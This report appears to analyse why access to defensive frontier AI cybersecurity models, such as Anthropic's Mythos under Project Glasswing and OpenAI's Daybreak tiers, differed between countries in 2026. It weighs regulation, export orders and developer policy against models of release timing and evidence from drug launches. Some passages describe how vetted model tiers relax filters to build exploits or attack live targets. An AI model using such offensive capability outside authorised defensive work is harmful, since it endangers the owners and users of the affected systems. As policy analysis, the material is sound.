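# How regulation creates gaps between countries in access to defensive frontier AI

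## Defensive AI models and the three causes of unequal access

Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, can search software for vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use, and write the repairs. Until recently, only a few skilled people could find the serious ones. Defensive access is permission for a company, public agency or volunteer programmer to use a frontier model on their own or shared software. In 2026 some countries got this access months after others, and some did not get it at all. Either case is an access gap. The gap can come from the laws of the country where people would use the model, from orders of the developer's home government, or from the developer's own decisions.

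### One skill, two uses

A programmer repairing a vulnerability and an intruder exploiting it both need to know where it is and, usually, how to trigger it. OpenAI's notice *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which might come from a team preparing a patch or from someone planning a break-in. Specialists call technology with this property dual-use.

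Developers cannot easily leave the skill out. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, notes that Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, did not train its Claude Mythos Preview for security work; the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists flaws the model found, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and sat on a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have patched both, but an attacker with the same model could have found them too, and would have had no reason to report them.

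A developer could try to make a public model refuse harmful requests and answer the rest, but many requests could help either an attacker or a defender. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes a user asking for a working attack on a published flaw. The ordinary GPT‑5.5 refuses and offers safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. The version for vetted defenders builds both the attack and a vulnerable test server, because defenders have to attack a patched system to check that the patch works. It still declines to run the attack against a live target, which GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, released to a smaller group under stronger checks, will do.

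This is why developers release such models in stages, starting with a few defenders and adding more as their filters improve. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the first stage as time for defenders to fix flaws before similar models reached the public or malicious users. The company expected this period to be short. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), it forecast that many competitors would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also admitted that it had not yet built filters strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to let defenders work, and that it knew of no one else who had.

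Fable 5, which Anthropic opened to the public in June, blocks ambiguous security work, while Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations. In August Anthropic began to build Mythos 5 into security products. Customers of these products receive a finished item, such as a suggested patch, and cannot prompt the model themselves. By November the public Fable 5.2 and the restricted Mythos 5.2 were the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, so they differed in their filters and in whether users had passed the checks.

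### Project Glasswing

A trusted-access programme releases a model only to users the developer has vetted. Anthropic launched one, Project Glasswing, on 7 April 2026. The twelve partners named at launch were Anthropic itself, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division, the chip companies NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network equipment maker Cisco, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received Mythos Preview. Participants could use it to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code, and to run penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a system with its owner's consent. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million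 tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations and promised a public report within 90 days. It had no plan to release Mythos Preview generally.

All twelve launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, as Mosk points out, and they are among the largest producers of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment on which other firms depend. A developer that wanted to protect the most users with the fewest licences might well have chosen much the same partners. But this choice meant that the gap in access between organisations was largely a gap between countries from the first day. The size of that gap is hard to say because Anthropic did not name the other 40 organisations. Some British organisations apparently had early access, since CPO Magazine's *Lead EU Cybersecurity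 Agency to Receive Early Access to Mythos AI* reported that nobody in Europe outside the United Kingdom had access until June.

On 2 June, eight weeks after the launch, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Each had to meet the company's security requirements before starting. They included operators and suppliers in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, and Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It did not publish the list. Business Today (2026), citing the Financial Times, named 14 of the countries. Seven are EU members (Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), and the others are Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Switzerland. Press reports said that Samsung, NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency,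 were due to join.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for a place before the extension. In October, Anthropic introduced a more regular procedure, with three tiers of access open to applicants. The lowest tier covers work such as malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. Individuals can apply for it, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days. The highest tier is for teams that test systems like power grids and interbank transfer networks. Existing Glasswing members moved into this tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives no target time for it, because the company reviews every applicant together with the US government.

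OpenAI had started first, launching its Trusted Access for Cyber programme on 5 February 2026. In August the company renamed the programme Daybreak and reorganised it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue loosens the filters on general models for approved defenders, and Daybreak Red adds models with special security training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0% of advanced requests in an internal test, while the general model completed 1.5% with its public filters and 2.0% with Blue access. Defenders in two countries can therefore have very different tools even when a developer lists both countries as served markets. Johnson's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026) reported in November that the latest model, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a limited number of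 Red customers.

A second supplier also gave defenders excluded from Glasswing an alternative. Security tests suggested that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured a wider gap on ExploitBench, a test of building working attacks, where Mosk reports scores of 57.2 for Mythos Preview and 40.7 for GPT-5.5. The loss may have been modest for defenders who mainly needed to find flaws, but it was probably larger for those who had to prove that a flaw was exploitable.

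### Three causes of an access gap

Recipient-side regulation means the rules of the jurisdiction where people would use the model. OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in late 2024, but it was still unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, which Fortune (2025) attributed to regulation. When a rule is clear, a firm can work out what compliance would cost and whether the market is worth it. An unclear rule creates compliance uncertainty, meaning the firm does not know whether a regulator or court would judge the release lawful. Either kind of rule may lead to withholding, a developer's decision to delay a release in a jurisdiction or not to make it there. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic affairs, reported that many European policymakers doubt this explanation and believe US companies slow their European launches to make a political point against the rules.

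Supplier-side control comes from the developer's home state. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive barred all foreign nationals from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching off both models for all customers.

The third cause is the developer's own choice, and Anthropic's ownership rule is the clearest example. The company already refused commercial service to firms based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, as RTÉ reported, but some reached its models through subsidiaries elsewhere. To close that route, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with headquarters in an unsupported region, wherever it operates.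 Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel such firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared that they would use Claude's outputs to train rival models, a technique called distillation. An executive estimated the lost revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025), which makes a purely commercial motive hard to believe.

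Seven months later, the rule determined who could never join Glasswing. Huawei and Lenovo sell equipment worldwide, but neither could obtain Mythos Preview, so they had to rely on weaker tools, including Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Mosk observes that this private restriction allocates a strategic technology along geopolitical lines, much as an export control would.

The three causes overlap in practice. Anthropic mentions "legal, regulatory, and security risks" in explaining its regional terms, which covers all three. The company consulted the US government for several weeks before the June extension, and the joint review of its highest tier gives the government a say in what is formally a private decision.

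### The two EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, protects any information about an identifiable person. Firms need one of six legal grounds, such as the person's consent, to collect or use this data, and people can ask a firm to show, correct or delete what it holds on them. The law also applies to firms outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it. Language models are trained on vast quantities of text, much of it from the web and full of names, biographies and opinions. Developers can't ask everyone concerned for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests", a ground that fails if those people's rights outweigh the firm's interest. Critics argue that people who posted on a forum years ago never expected this use, and that developers can't readily delete one person's data from a trained model. In December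 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests could justify training, but said this must be assessed case by case, so developers remain quite uncertain about whether they comply.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly sorts uses of AI by their risk, as the European Commission's *AI Act* overview explains, but it has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Most of a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for payment or free. Heavier duties apply to models with systemic risk, a category that the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The provider of such a model has to:

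- evaluate it, including by simulated attacks;
- assess and reduce the risks it could create across the EU;
- report serious incidents;
- secure the model itself against intruders.

The Act's preamble lists offensive cyber capabilities among those risks, so the same skills that make a model valuable to defenders also subject it to closer scrutiny.

A provider that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The rules have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). When Glasswing began in April 2026, the Commission could not yet fine providers for breaking them.

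### Telling the causes apart

The central question is which cause produced which gap, and how an outsider could tell. French and German companies waited at least eight weeks for access to Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. The cause could have been EU law, the US government's wariness of foreign users, or the developer's choice to begin with the American firms whose software most people use.

Each cause would exclude a different set of users. A recipient-side rule such as the EU's AI Act applies by territory, so it should delay access for users in the EU but not in similar countries outside it. But organisations in Switzerland, Japan and New Zealand, where the AI Act does not apply, joined in the same June extension as the French and German ones. This counts against EU law as the main cause of the gap in the first eight weeks, though not decisively, since some of the 40 unnamed early recipients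 may have come from those countries. An export order typically applies by nationality or destination and starts on a known date. A developer's terms can also divide users within the same territory. The ownership rule, for example, would exclude a Chinese-owned company in Munich but admit a German-owned one.

A second comparison is with Britain, which kept a close copy of the GDPR when it left the EU but has no AI Act. A delay in both places therefore suggests data protection law as the cause, while a delay only in the EU suggests the AI Act or another purely EU law. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a Centre for the Governance of AI study of 375 model releases, compared the two markets and traced most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

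Firms' stated reasons for a late launch are weaker evidence, because a company that dislikes a law gains by blaming it, and officials who wrote the law gain by blaming the company. Compliance uncertainty is the hardest cause to identify, because a firm that fears an ambiguous rule and a firm that is in no hurry both do nothing. The best evidence would be a release soon after a regulator clarified a rule without changing its substance, for instance by publishing written guidance.

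## How a firm decides whether to release in a jurisdiction

A firm that is unsure whether a release would be lawful can release now, stay out for good, or wait until a regulator or court settles what the rule means. Economists have studied the same choice for factories and export markets since about 1980, and a short calculation captures most of it. It needs five quantities:

- R is the benefit of releasing in the jurisdiction, mostly revenue.
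- K is the cost of complying with the rules as the firm understands them, such as legal work, tests and documents.
- p is the probability that a regulator or court judges the release unlawful anyway.
- L is the loss in that case, including the fine and any revenue the firm has to give up.
- d is the share of the product's value that is left, between 0 and 1, if the firm waits for a ruling.

Releasing now is worth R − K − pL. A firm that waits will release only if the ruling is favorable, which has probability 1 − p, and by then the product has lost some of its value. Waiting is therefore worth d(1 − p)(R − K). The table compares the two for illustrative values of K = 10, L = 300 and d = 0.5, where the money amounts could be in millions of dollars.

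| Benefit R | Probability p | Release now | Wait | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 60 | 40.5 | Release |
| 30 | 0.1 | −10 | 9 | Wait |
| 30 | 0.02 | 14 | 9.8 | Release |

From the second row to the third, the firm becomes surer that its release is lawful, while the rule stays equally strict and the costs of compliance and of losing in court don't change. The firm releases the product worth 30 only if p is below about 3.4%, but it releases the product worth 100 at any p below about 17.6%. The same legal doubt can therefore stop only the less valuable product.

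### The value of waiting

Bernanke (1983), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that when a firm cannot undo an investment and will know more later, an expected return above the cost is not enough to justify investing, contrary to what business schools used to teach. An earlier working paper, Bernanke (1980), gave the correct rule in words. A firm should invest only if the cost of delay exceeds the probability that the commitment will prove a mistake, multiplied by the size of that mistake.

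Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example in which a firm does better by waiting to invest. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $100 today, but next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building today has an expected profit of $300. Waiting a year, and building only if the price rises, has an expected profit of $386. By waiting, the firm loses a year's sales but avoids owning an $800 factory that is worth only $550 if the price falls. If the factory cost less than $642, the lost sales would matter more and the firm should build at once. Dixit and Pindyck, in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), developed this reasoning into a general theory that treats the chance to invest as an option, which the firm uses up by investing.

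For a developer, the ruling takes the place of the price change. For the product worth 30 at p = 0.1, waiting costs the firm 10, half of the net benefit of 20, if the release would have been lawful. If it would have been unlawful, releasing costs 280. The expected loss is 0.9 × 10 = 9 from waiting and 0.1 × 280 = 28 from releasing, so the firm waits.

The comparison leaves out any extra profit from a favourable ruling, because the firm would earn it whether or not it had waited. Bernanke called this the bad news principle. *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"* (Maoz, 2004) applies it to regulation and finds that a rule that reduces only the profits of very successful projects does not change when firms enter. A regulator that wants early releases should therefore worry more about the penalty for an honest mistake than about the burden on successful firms.

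Waiting to release a model can use up much of its value to the developer. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported a three-month wait. If a model's value lies in its head start over competitors, which Anthropic put at 6 to 12 months, and erodes evenly, a three-month wait leaves half to three quarters of it, so d is between 0.5 and 0.75. A two-year court case would leave almost nothing. The firm would then have no real option to wait, and would either release at its own risk or stay out.

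A regulator's promise of guidance can lead a firm to delay release. Bernanke noted that uncertainty gives no reason to delay when it is unlikely to shrink soon. Suppose a product is worth 60, with the other numbers unchanged and p at 0.1. Releasing now is worth 20, so the firm releases if it expects no ruling. If the regulator then promises guidance within a few months, waiting is worth 22.5, so the firm waits.

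Unlike a factory owner, the developer of a hosted model can switch its product off. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) shows that the ability to pull out makes a firm more willing to act now, which counteracts the value of waiting. But switching off a model does not cancel a fine for the months it was running. L is therefore most of what makes a release hard to undo, and a regulator could reduce it by letting firms that acted in good faith withdraw without penalty.

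### Known costs and uncertain ones

Suppose the rule in the last example were clear but cost the firm 30 more to obey, equal to the expected loss (pL) under the unclear rule. Releasing now would still be worth 20, but waiting would be worth only 10 because the firm would learn nothing from the delay, so it would release immediately. Two rules with the same expected cost can therefore affect timing differently. Under a clear but expensive rule, some firms never release and the rest release immediately, while an unclear rule leads some firms to wait.

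The best evidence for this comes from trade. In 2000 the United States charged an average tariff of 4% on Chinese goods, but Congress had voted every year in the 1990s on whether to end China's normal trading status, which would have raised the average to 31%. China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001 removed that threat but left the tariffs almost unchanged. Handley and Limão (2017), in *Policy Uncertainty, Trade, and Welfare*, attribute about a third of the growth in Chinese exports to the US between 2000 and 2005 to the end of the threat. Exports grew faster in industries where the threatened increase was largest, and the effect appeared only where exporters had to make an upfront investment they could not recover, as the theory implies. The parallel with AI is imperfect because exporters knew what the higher tariff would be and were unsure only whether it would come, whereas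 a developer may also be unsure what the law requires.

Evidence on innovation supports the same conclusion less directly. *What Affects Innovation More* (2017) compared patenting in 43 countries and found that it dropped significantly around national elections, when future policy was uncertain, but on average did not depend on which policy was in force. Elections create uncertainty about much besides regulation, though the drop was larger in industries that rely heavily on innovation.

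*Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first medical device of a new kind spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in US approval than the devices that followed it. Technical novelty explained little of this delay, and approval times fell once the regulator published objective guidelines. The first company seems to bear the delay while the rules become clear, and its competitors then benefit from that clarity. An AI developer in the same position has a reason to let a competitor go first, and if every developer waits, a country may face delays in getting all of their models.

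Legal uncertainty doesn't always deter a firm from releasing a model, since it may go ahead if it thinks regulators are unlikely to notice or act. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017) argues that more uncertainty harms firms when enforcement is targeted, meaning that larger departures from the law are more likely to bring a case. Enforcement against the most capable AI models is probably targeted in this sense, because only a few companies make them, the European Commission knows who they are, and a serious breach would be hard to miss.

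### Why a small defensive programme is easy to stop

A defensive programme for a few dozen organisations earns little in any one country, but the AI Act's maximum fine scales with the provider's worldwide turnover. A developer with a turnover of $50 billion, for example, would face a maximum fine of 3%, or $1.5 billion. If it were considering a programme for 20 European organisations that would each pay $1 million a year, with compliance costs of $5 million and d at 0.5, a one-in-200 chance of the maximum fine would be enough to make waiting the better choice. The same developer might also have a consumer product that would earn $2 billion in Europe and cost $50 million to make compliant. If the fine were the only penalty, it would still profit from releasing this product even if it were certain to pay the maximum.

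The comparison exaggerates the difference, because a regulator would seldom impose the maximum fine on a cooperating firm. If the fine were a tenth of that size, the programme could tolerate about a 5% chance of being fined. Even then, the consumer product could tolerate a much higher chance. Bill Echikson, a senior fellow at the Digital Innovation Initiative, told Fortune that companies were delaying European launches because of uncertainty, "especially around penalties and fines", which the formula represents as pL.

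Compliance costs are less of an obstacle for a firm that already sells a public model in the EU, because it has paid most of them. If its restricted version differs from the public one mainly in its filters, as Anthropic's now does, giving European defenders access should add little cost, and the remaining legal doubt would be about the looser filters.

A programme may also be worth more to the developer than its sales. Anthropic subsidised Glasswing heavily, so it can't have been counting mainly on revenue. A bank that cannot use a tool in Frankfurt may not want to build its security work around that tool in New York, so a European release can also bring in some American sales. Reputation matters too, particularly for a company that has publicly promised defenders a head start. In the worked example, these benefits would have to add about 35 to the product worth 30 before the firm released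 it at p = 0.1, but only about 9 at p = 0.05. They could plausibly change a close decision, but they are less likely to outweigh serious legal doubt.

Government goodwill is harder to value. A developer that gives public agencies early access may get a more sympathetic hearing from regulators, which would lower p. Withholding access can do the opposite. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) included the phrase "wake-up call" in June, when a US order had caused the halt. A developer that chose to cut Europe off could expect a worse reception. But the developer's home government may prefer that foreigners wait, and a firm that depends on it for contracts or permission would have to weigh that government's goodwill against the goodwill of foreign governments.

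The firm's calculation leaves out users' losses. If a hospital is hacked because it found a flaw three months late, the hospital and its patients bear the harm, and the developer's R hardly changes. A firm can therefore make the right decision for itself and still leave a country worse off.

### Separating users, setting precedents and bargaining

The calculation so far assumes that a firm can release in one country without releasing in another. Where it can't, R covers every market at once, and the firm must either obey the strictest rule everywhere or release nowhere. Separating countries can be hard for a public product, as when the US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models for everyone. A vetted programme is easier to divide because the developer knows each member. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco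 and the industrial security firm Dragos kept their access to the preview version of Mythos after the order, while ENISA was among those cut off. When separation is easy, a firm that withholds gives up only the local benefit, which is already small in a defensive programme.

Releasing a model in one country may also create costs in others. Suppose a regulator will approve a model if the developer hands over detailed test results. The rule is clear, so p is zero, and a product worth 30 with compliance costs of 10 is worth releasing. But if there is a one-in-four chance that other governments will then demand the same results, at a total cost of 100, the expected cost of the precedent is 25 and the release is worth −5. The firm stays out even though it knows exactly what the law requires. Drug companies face a similar problem where governments base prices on what other countries pay. Guidance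 can't remove the risk of a precedent, but the regulator could help by keeping the test results confidential.

A firm may also withhold a product to bargain for a softer rule. In the earlier example of a product worth 100, releasing is worth 60 and waiting 40.5. If holding the product back gave the firm a 10% chance of a rule change worth 250 across all its future products, waiting would be worth 65.5, and the firm would withhold a product it could profitably sell. Echikson also thought this motive was possible. Companies increasingly blame the rules in public, according to Euronews (2026), but a firm would do so whether it was bargaining or sincerely worried about a fine.

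### What the evidence should look like

The formula has five quantities to adjust, so anyone can make it fit a single release after the fact. It is more useful for comparisons in which most of the quantities stay the same.

If compliance uncertainty is a common cause of gaps, products that earn little locally should arrive late more often than mass-market products from the same developer under the same law. For example, a developer might release the same new model to European consumers on the first day and to European defenders months later. Defenders in countries without the law would probably not face this delay.

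The EU has about 450 million people and Britain fewer than 70 million, so R should be larger in the EU for almost any product. If their laws were equally clear and enforced equally, the EU should seldom get a model later than Britain. If models regularly reached Britain first, that would suggest developers expect a higher p or L in the EU.

The timing of releases should also help distinguish the effects of clear and unclear rules. Under a clear rule, a delay should last about as long as the compliance work. If a rule is unclear and the regulator has promised to explain it, developers should release fewer models before the explanation and more soon after it. The first developer to enter should wait longer than those that follow. The Commission's power to fine starts in August 2026, but that date is an imprecise test. A model released in May would normally still be on the market in August,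 so the prospect of fines could have deterred a developer months earlier.

Guidance should persuade a developer that was worried about its legal position to release, but it should do little for one that fears a precedent. A firm that is bargaining would want the rule itself to change. Neither guidance nor a rule change in the recipient country would close a gap caused by an export order. That gap should close when the home government lifts the order, whatever the recipient's regulators have done.

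## What drug launches show about delay

Developers have released only a few hundred frontier models, and outsiders rarely learn the legal reasoning behind a late release. Medicines offer far more evidence on why firms launch late or never in some countries. Commercial databases record when each new drug went on sale in dozens of countries since the early 1980s. The active ingredient is the same everywhere, so researchers can count the months from a drug's first sale anywhere to its launch in each country. The patent keeps running whether or not the firm is selling the drug, so the firm has a strong reason to launch early.

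Firms launch many drugs late or not at all. In *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman (2016) tracked the launches of 642 drugs, first sold between 1983 and 2002, in up to 76 countries. Ten years after a drug's first sale, firms had made only 41% of the possible launches. Lovastatin, a cholesterol drug with peak US sales of more than $1 billion a year, reached Egypt twelve years after the United States approved it.

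A drug can launch late because the regulator takes time to approve it, the government will accept only a low price, or the market is too small to repay the cost of entering.

### Approval time and the "drug lag"

Before 1962, US law required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. Congress added the second requirement that year, after thalidomide, a sedative sold in Europe and elsewhere, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The United States largely escaped because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had withheld approval.

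New drugs then took longer to reach American patients, and critics began writing about a US "drug lag" behind other industrial countries. *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs* (Danzon, Wang and Wang, 2005) traces the debate to studies from the 1970s. The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain, and the economist Sam Peltzman argued that consumers had lost more by missing good drugs than they gained by avoiding useless ones.

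Defenders of the amendments replied that slower approval also kept harmful drugs out, so a count of late launches overstates the loss. Cockburn and colleagues found some support for this using a World Bank measure of the quality of each country's bureaucracy. An improvement of one standard deviation lengthened the wait for FDA-approved drugs by 3% and for other drugs by almost 50%. Careful regulators seem to have delayed mainly the weaker products. The test is imperfect because some drugs lacked FDA approval only because nobody had applied for it. Danzon and colleagues suspect that firms that didn't apply expected their applications to fail, though some may have developed a drug only for their home market.

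The United States later reduced its delays while still requiring proof that a drug worked. In the 1990s it began charging firms fees for reviewing their drugs and used the money to hire more reviewers. By the end of the decade, new drugs usually launched there first, ahead of Europe and Japan. A staff shortage had evidently caused some of the drug lag.

### One approval, many launch dates

In 1995 the EU introduced a central procedure that approves a drug for every member state at once. Danzon and colleagues used it to separate the effect of approval from the effect of price. They studied 85 drugs that first went on sale between October 1994 and October 1998 and had reached the United States or Britain. Both countries had strict standards, which suggested that the drugs could pass almost anywhere. By September 1999, firms had made 1,167 launches across 25 countries, about 55% of the possible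 number. The United States received 73 of the drugs, on average 4.2 months after their first launch anywhere. Japan received 13, after an average of 23.5 months.

Firms used the EU's central procedure for 29 of the drugs, so approval came on the same day in every member state. The table shows how many of these drugs reached each of five member states.

| Country | Launches, all 85 drugs | Launches, 29 drugs with EU-wide approval |
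|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 62 (73%) | 22 (76%) |
| Germany | 66 (78%) | 21 (72%) |
| Greece | 45 (53%) | 12 (41%) |
| Italy | 44 (52%) | 8 (28%) |
| Portugal | 26 (31%) | 5 (17%) |

Launches still varied between countries with a common approval date. The 29 drugs were newer, so firms had less time to launch them before the count ended, but that would have lowered the shares launched in Denmark and Germany too.

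Danzon and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to price negotiations. In most of these countries, the public health system pays for a drug only after the government and the firm agree on its price. Germany and Britain were exceptions at the time. Firms could also have delayed launches in small markets for commercial reasons, so this explanation may be slightly too strong. To check, the researchers estimated what each drug would earn in each country from the prices and sales of older drugs for similar conditions. Among drugs not yet on sale in a country, a 10% higher expected price was associated with a 2.7% higher chance of launch in any given month, and a 10% larger expected sales volume with a 1.0% higher chance.

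Price did not explain every delay. Japan had the highest expected prices of the 25 countries, more than 13 times Poland's, but the fewest launches. Danzon and colleagues suspect slow approval was the reason, whereas low prices seem to have been the main obstacle in Portugal. Firms also often launch late in Canada, even though it pays relatively high prices for patented drugs, according to *The impact of proposed price regulations* (2024).

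In a much larger sample, Cockburn and colleagues also found that countries with strict price controls waited about 25% longer for a drug than similar countries with weak controls or none. But whatever leads governments to adopt price controls may also affect launches. The researchers therefore predicted each country's rules from its politics, such as how hard its institutions make it to change policy and whether its government leaned left or right, and based their estimate only on the predicted rules. The estimated increase in delay rose to more than 80%. This method works only if politics affects drug launches solely through the rules on prices and patents, which is debatable, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

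Market size also mattered. A quarter of drugs reached high-income countries within about two years, but low-income countries waited about nine years for the same share. Long patents on the drug itself shortened the wait by about 55% compared with no such patent. Patents and freedom to set prices raise the firm's expected profit but also make drugs more expensive, so a country that gets drugs sooner may have more patients who can't afford them.

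Because Britain left the EU system, EU drug approvals have not covered Great Britain since 2021, and firms have to obtain a separate British approval. Cockburn and colleagues point out that a firm has to pay its launch costs again in each country, because few countries outside blocs such as the EU recognise one another's approvals. Requiring a separate British approval should therefore delay drugs with modest expected sales the most, unless Britain relies heavily on other regulators' reviews.

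### When a low price crosses a border

Many governments decide what to pay for a drug partly by looking at its price abroad, a practice called external reference pricing. Suppose a firm sells a million packs a year in a rich country at €50 each, and could sell 100,000 a year in a poorer one at €20. Sales in the poorer country would bring in €2 million a year, but if the rich country then cut its price to the average of the two, €35, the firm would lose €15 million a year there. The firm would earn more by staying out of the poorer country, even if each pack costs almost nothing to make.

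Low prices can also spread through parallel trade, in which a wholesaler buys a drug where it is cheap and resells it where it is expensive. EU law allows this between member states. While Britain was a member, a firm that accepted a low French price could therefore earn less in Britain, as Danzon and colleagues point out. They found that the countries most likely to be sources of these exports, including Portugal, Greece and Spain, had fewer and later launches than their prices and market sizes would predict.

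The firms in that study also used the EU's central procedure for only 29 of the 80 drugs that were eligible, and they were less likely to choose it for drugs with large expected European sales. A single approval means the same packs and doses everywhere, which makes resale easier. Firms may therefore turn down a common approval if it makes their markets harder to keep separate.

*Pharmaceutical Price Controls and Entry Strategies* (Kyle 2007) found that launches in low-price European countries slowed further after parallel imports became legal. This is strong evidence that fear of spillovers delays launches, because the change made a low price in one country more costly to the firm in others, whatever the first country's own price rules. The sample, described in an earlier draft (Kyle 2003), covered 1,604 drugs from 310 firms in 28 countries between 1980 and 2000. A drug that had already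 launched in a price-controlled country such as France or Italy was less likely to launch in the remaining countries. If the next country also controlled prices, an earlier launch in Australia, France, Italy or Japan reduced the chance by a further 15 to 25%.

Kyle warned that the measure of price controls was crude because it recorded only whether a country had them. Only four countries introduced them during the period, so the results rest mostly on comparisons between countries, which may differ in other ways, such as their safety rules.

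*Reference Pricing as a Deterrent to Entry* (Maini and Pammolli, 2023) estimates that reference pricing delayed entry into eight lower-income European countries by up to a year per drug. The estimate comes from a model of how firms choose where to launch, built with European sales data from 2002 to 2012. The paper also calculates that the EU could keep reference pricing and remove these delays by paying firms about €18 million per drug. In the example above, the firm would need at least €13 million a year to enter the poorer country.

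In 2026 the United States became the most important country to tie its drug prices to those abroad, with a "most-favoured-nation" policy that aims to lower them to the level other wealthy countries pay. US drug sales in 2000 were $97 billion, against $51 billion in the five largest European markets combined, according to Kyle's draft. A discount in one European country could therefore cost a firm far more in the United States than it earns in that country. If so, the delays that reference pricing caused in Europe's poorer countries could spread to its richest.

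In September, Euronews' *US push to cut drug prices could mean longer waits* (2026) raised the prospect of longer waits for European patients. EconoTimes' *Biopharma Survey Flags EU5 Launch Risks Under U.S. MFN Policy* reported in October that drug companies were considering delaying or skipping launches in Europe's main markets. The survey had only 16 respondents, and it recorded changed plans but no confirmed cancellations. Stella Vnook, acting head of the biotech firm Kaida BioPharma, asked in Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) whether companies would launch in some countries at all.

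Such statements are also useful in negotiations. In 2001 Pfizer's chairman told the Financial Times that the company was launching its drugs later and later in France, and would stop launching them there if the government kept pressing for lower prices. European governments are bargaining too, and have considered a unified European drug price (Fattorini 2026, *MFN sparks defiance from Europe's larger nations, uncertainty among smaller ones*). A single price would leave the United States no unusually low price to copy, but poorer countries would probably have to pay more.

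If European launches do slip, an American policy about American prices will have delayed foreigners' access without any restriction on exports.

### Uncertainty about the regulator

Price controls and approval requirements are mostly known in advance, so medical devices are a better test of uncertainty. The first device of a new kind may reach the FDA before the agency has decided how to judge it. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* found that reviews of these first devices took 34% longer, and that the delay cost their makers at least 7% of the total expense of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier research found that the first drug of its kind instead had an advantage with regulators. One possible reason for the difference is that drug makers have long known what kind of trial the FDA expects, whereas new devices can differ so much that no standard test exists.

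For nine types of device, the FDA published guidelines on what an application had to contain and how it would evaluate the product. The guidelines cut approval times for later entrants by about 40%, or 6.1 months, according to Smith School of Business' *counting the costs and opportunities of medical tech regulation*. That is close to the 7.2 extra months the first entrants had spent in review, so unclear requirements may have caused most of their delay, though the two figures come from different comparisons.

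The FDA may have written its guidelines only once it understood a device, in which case reviews would have become faster even without them. The study covered only nine device types, and it measured how long the FDA's reviews took, so it can't show how many firms waited to apply until another firm had gone first.

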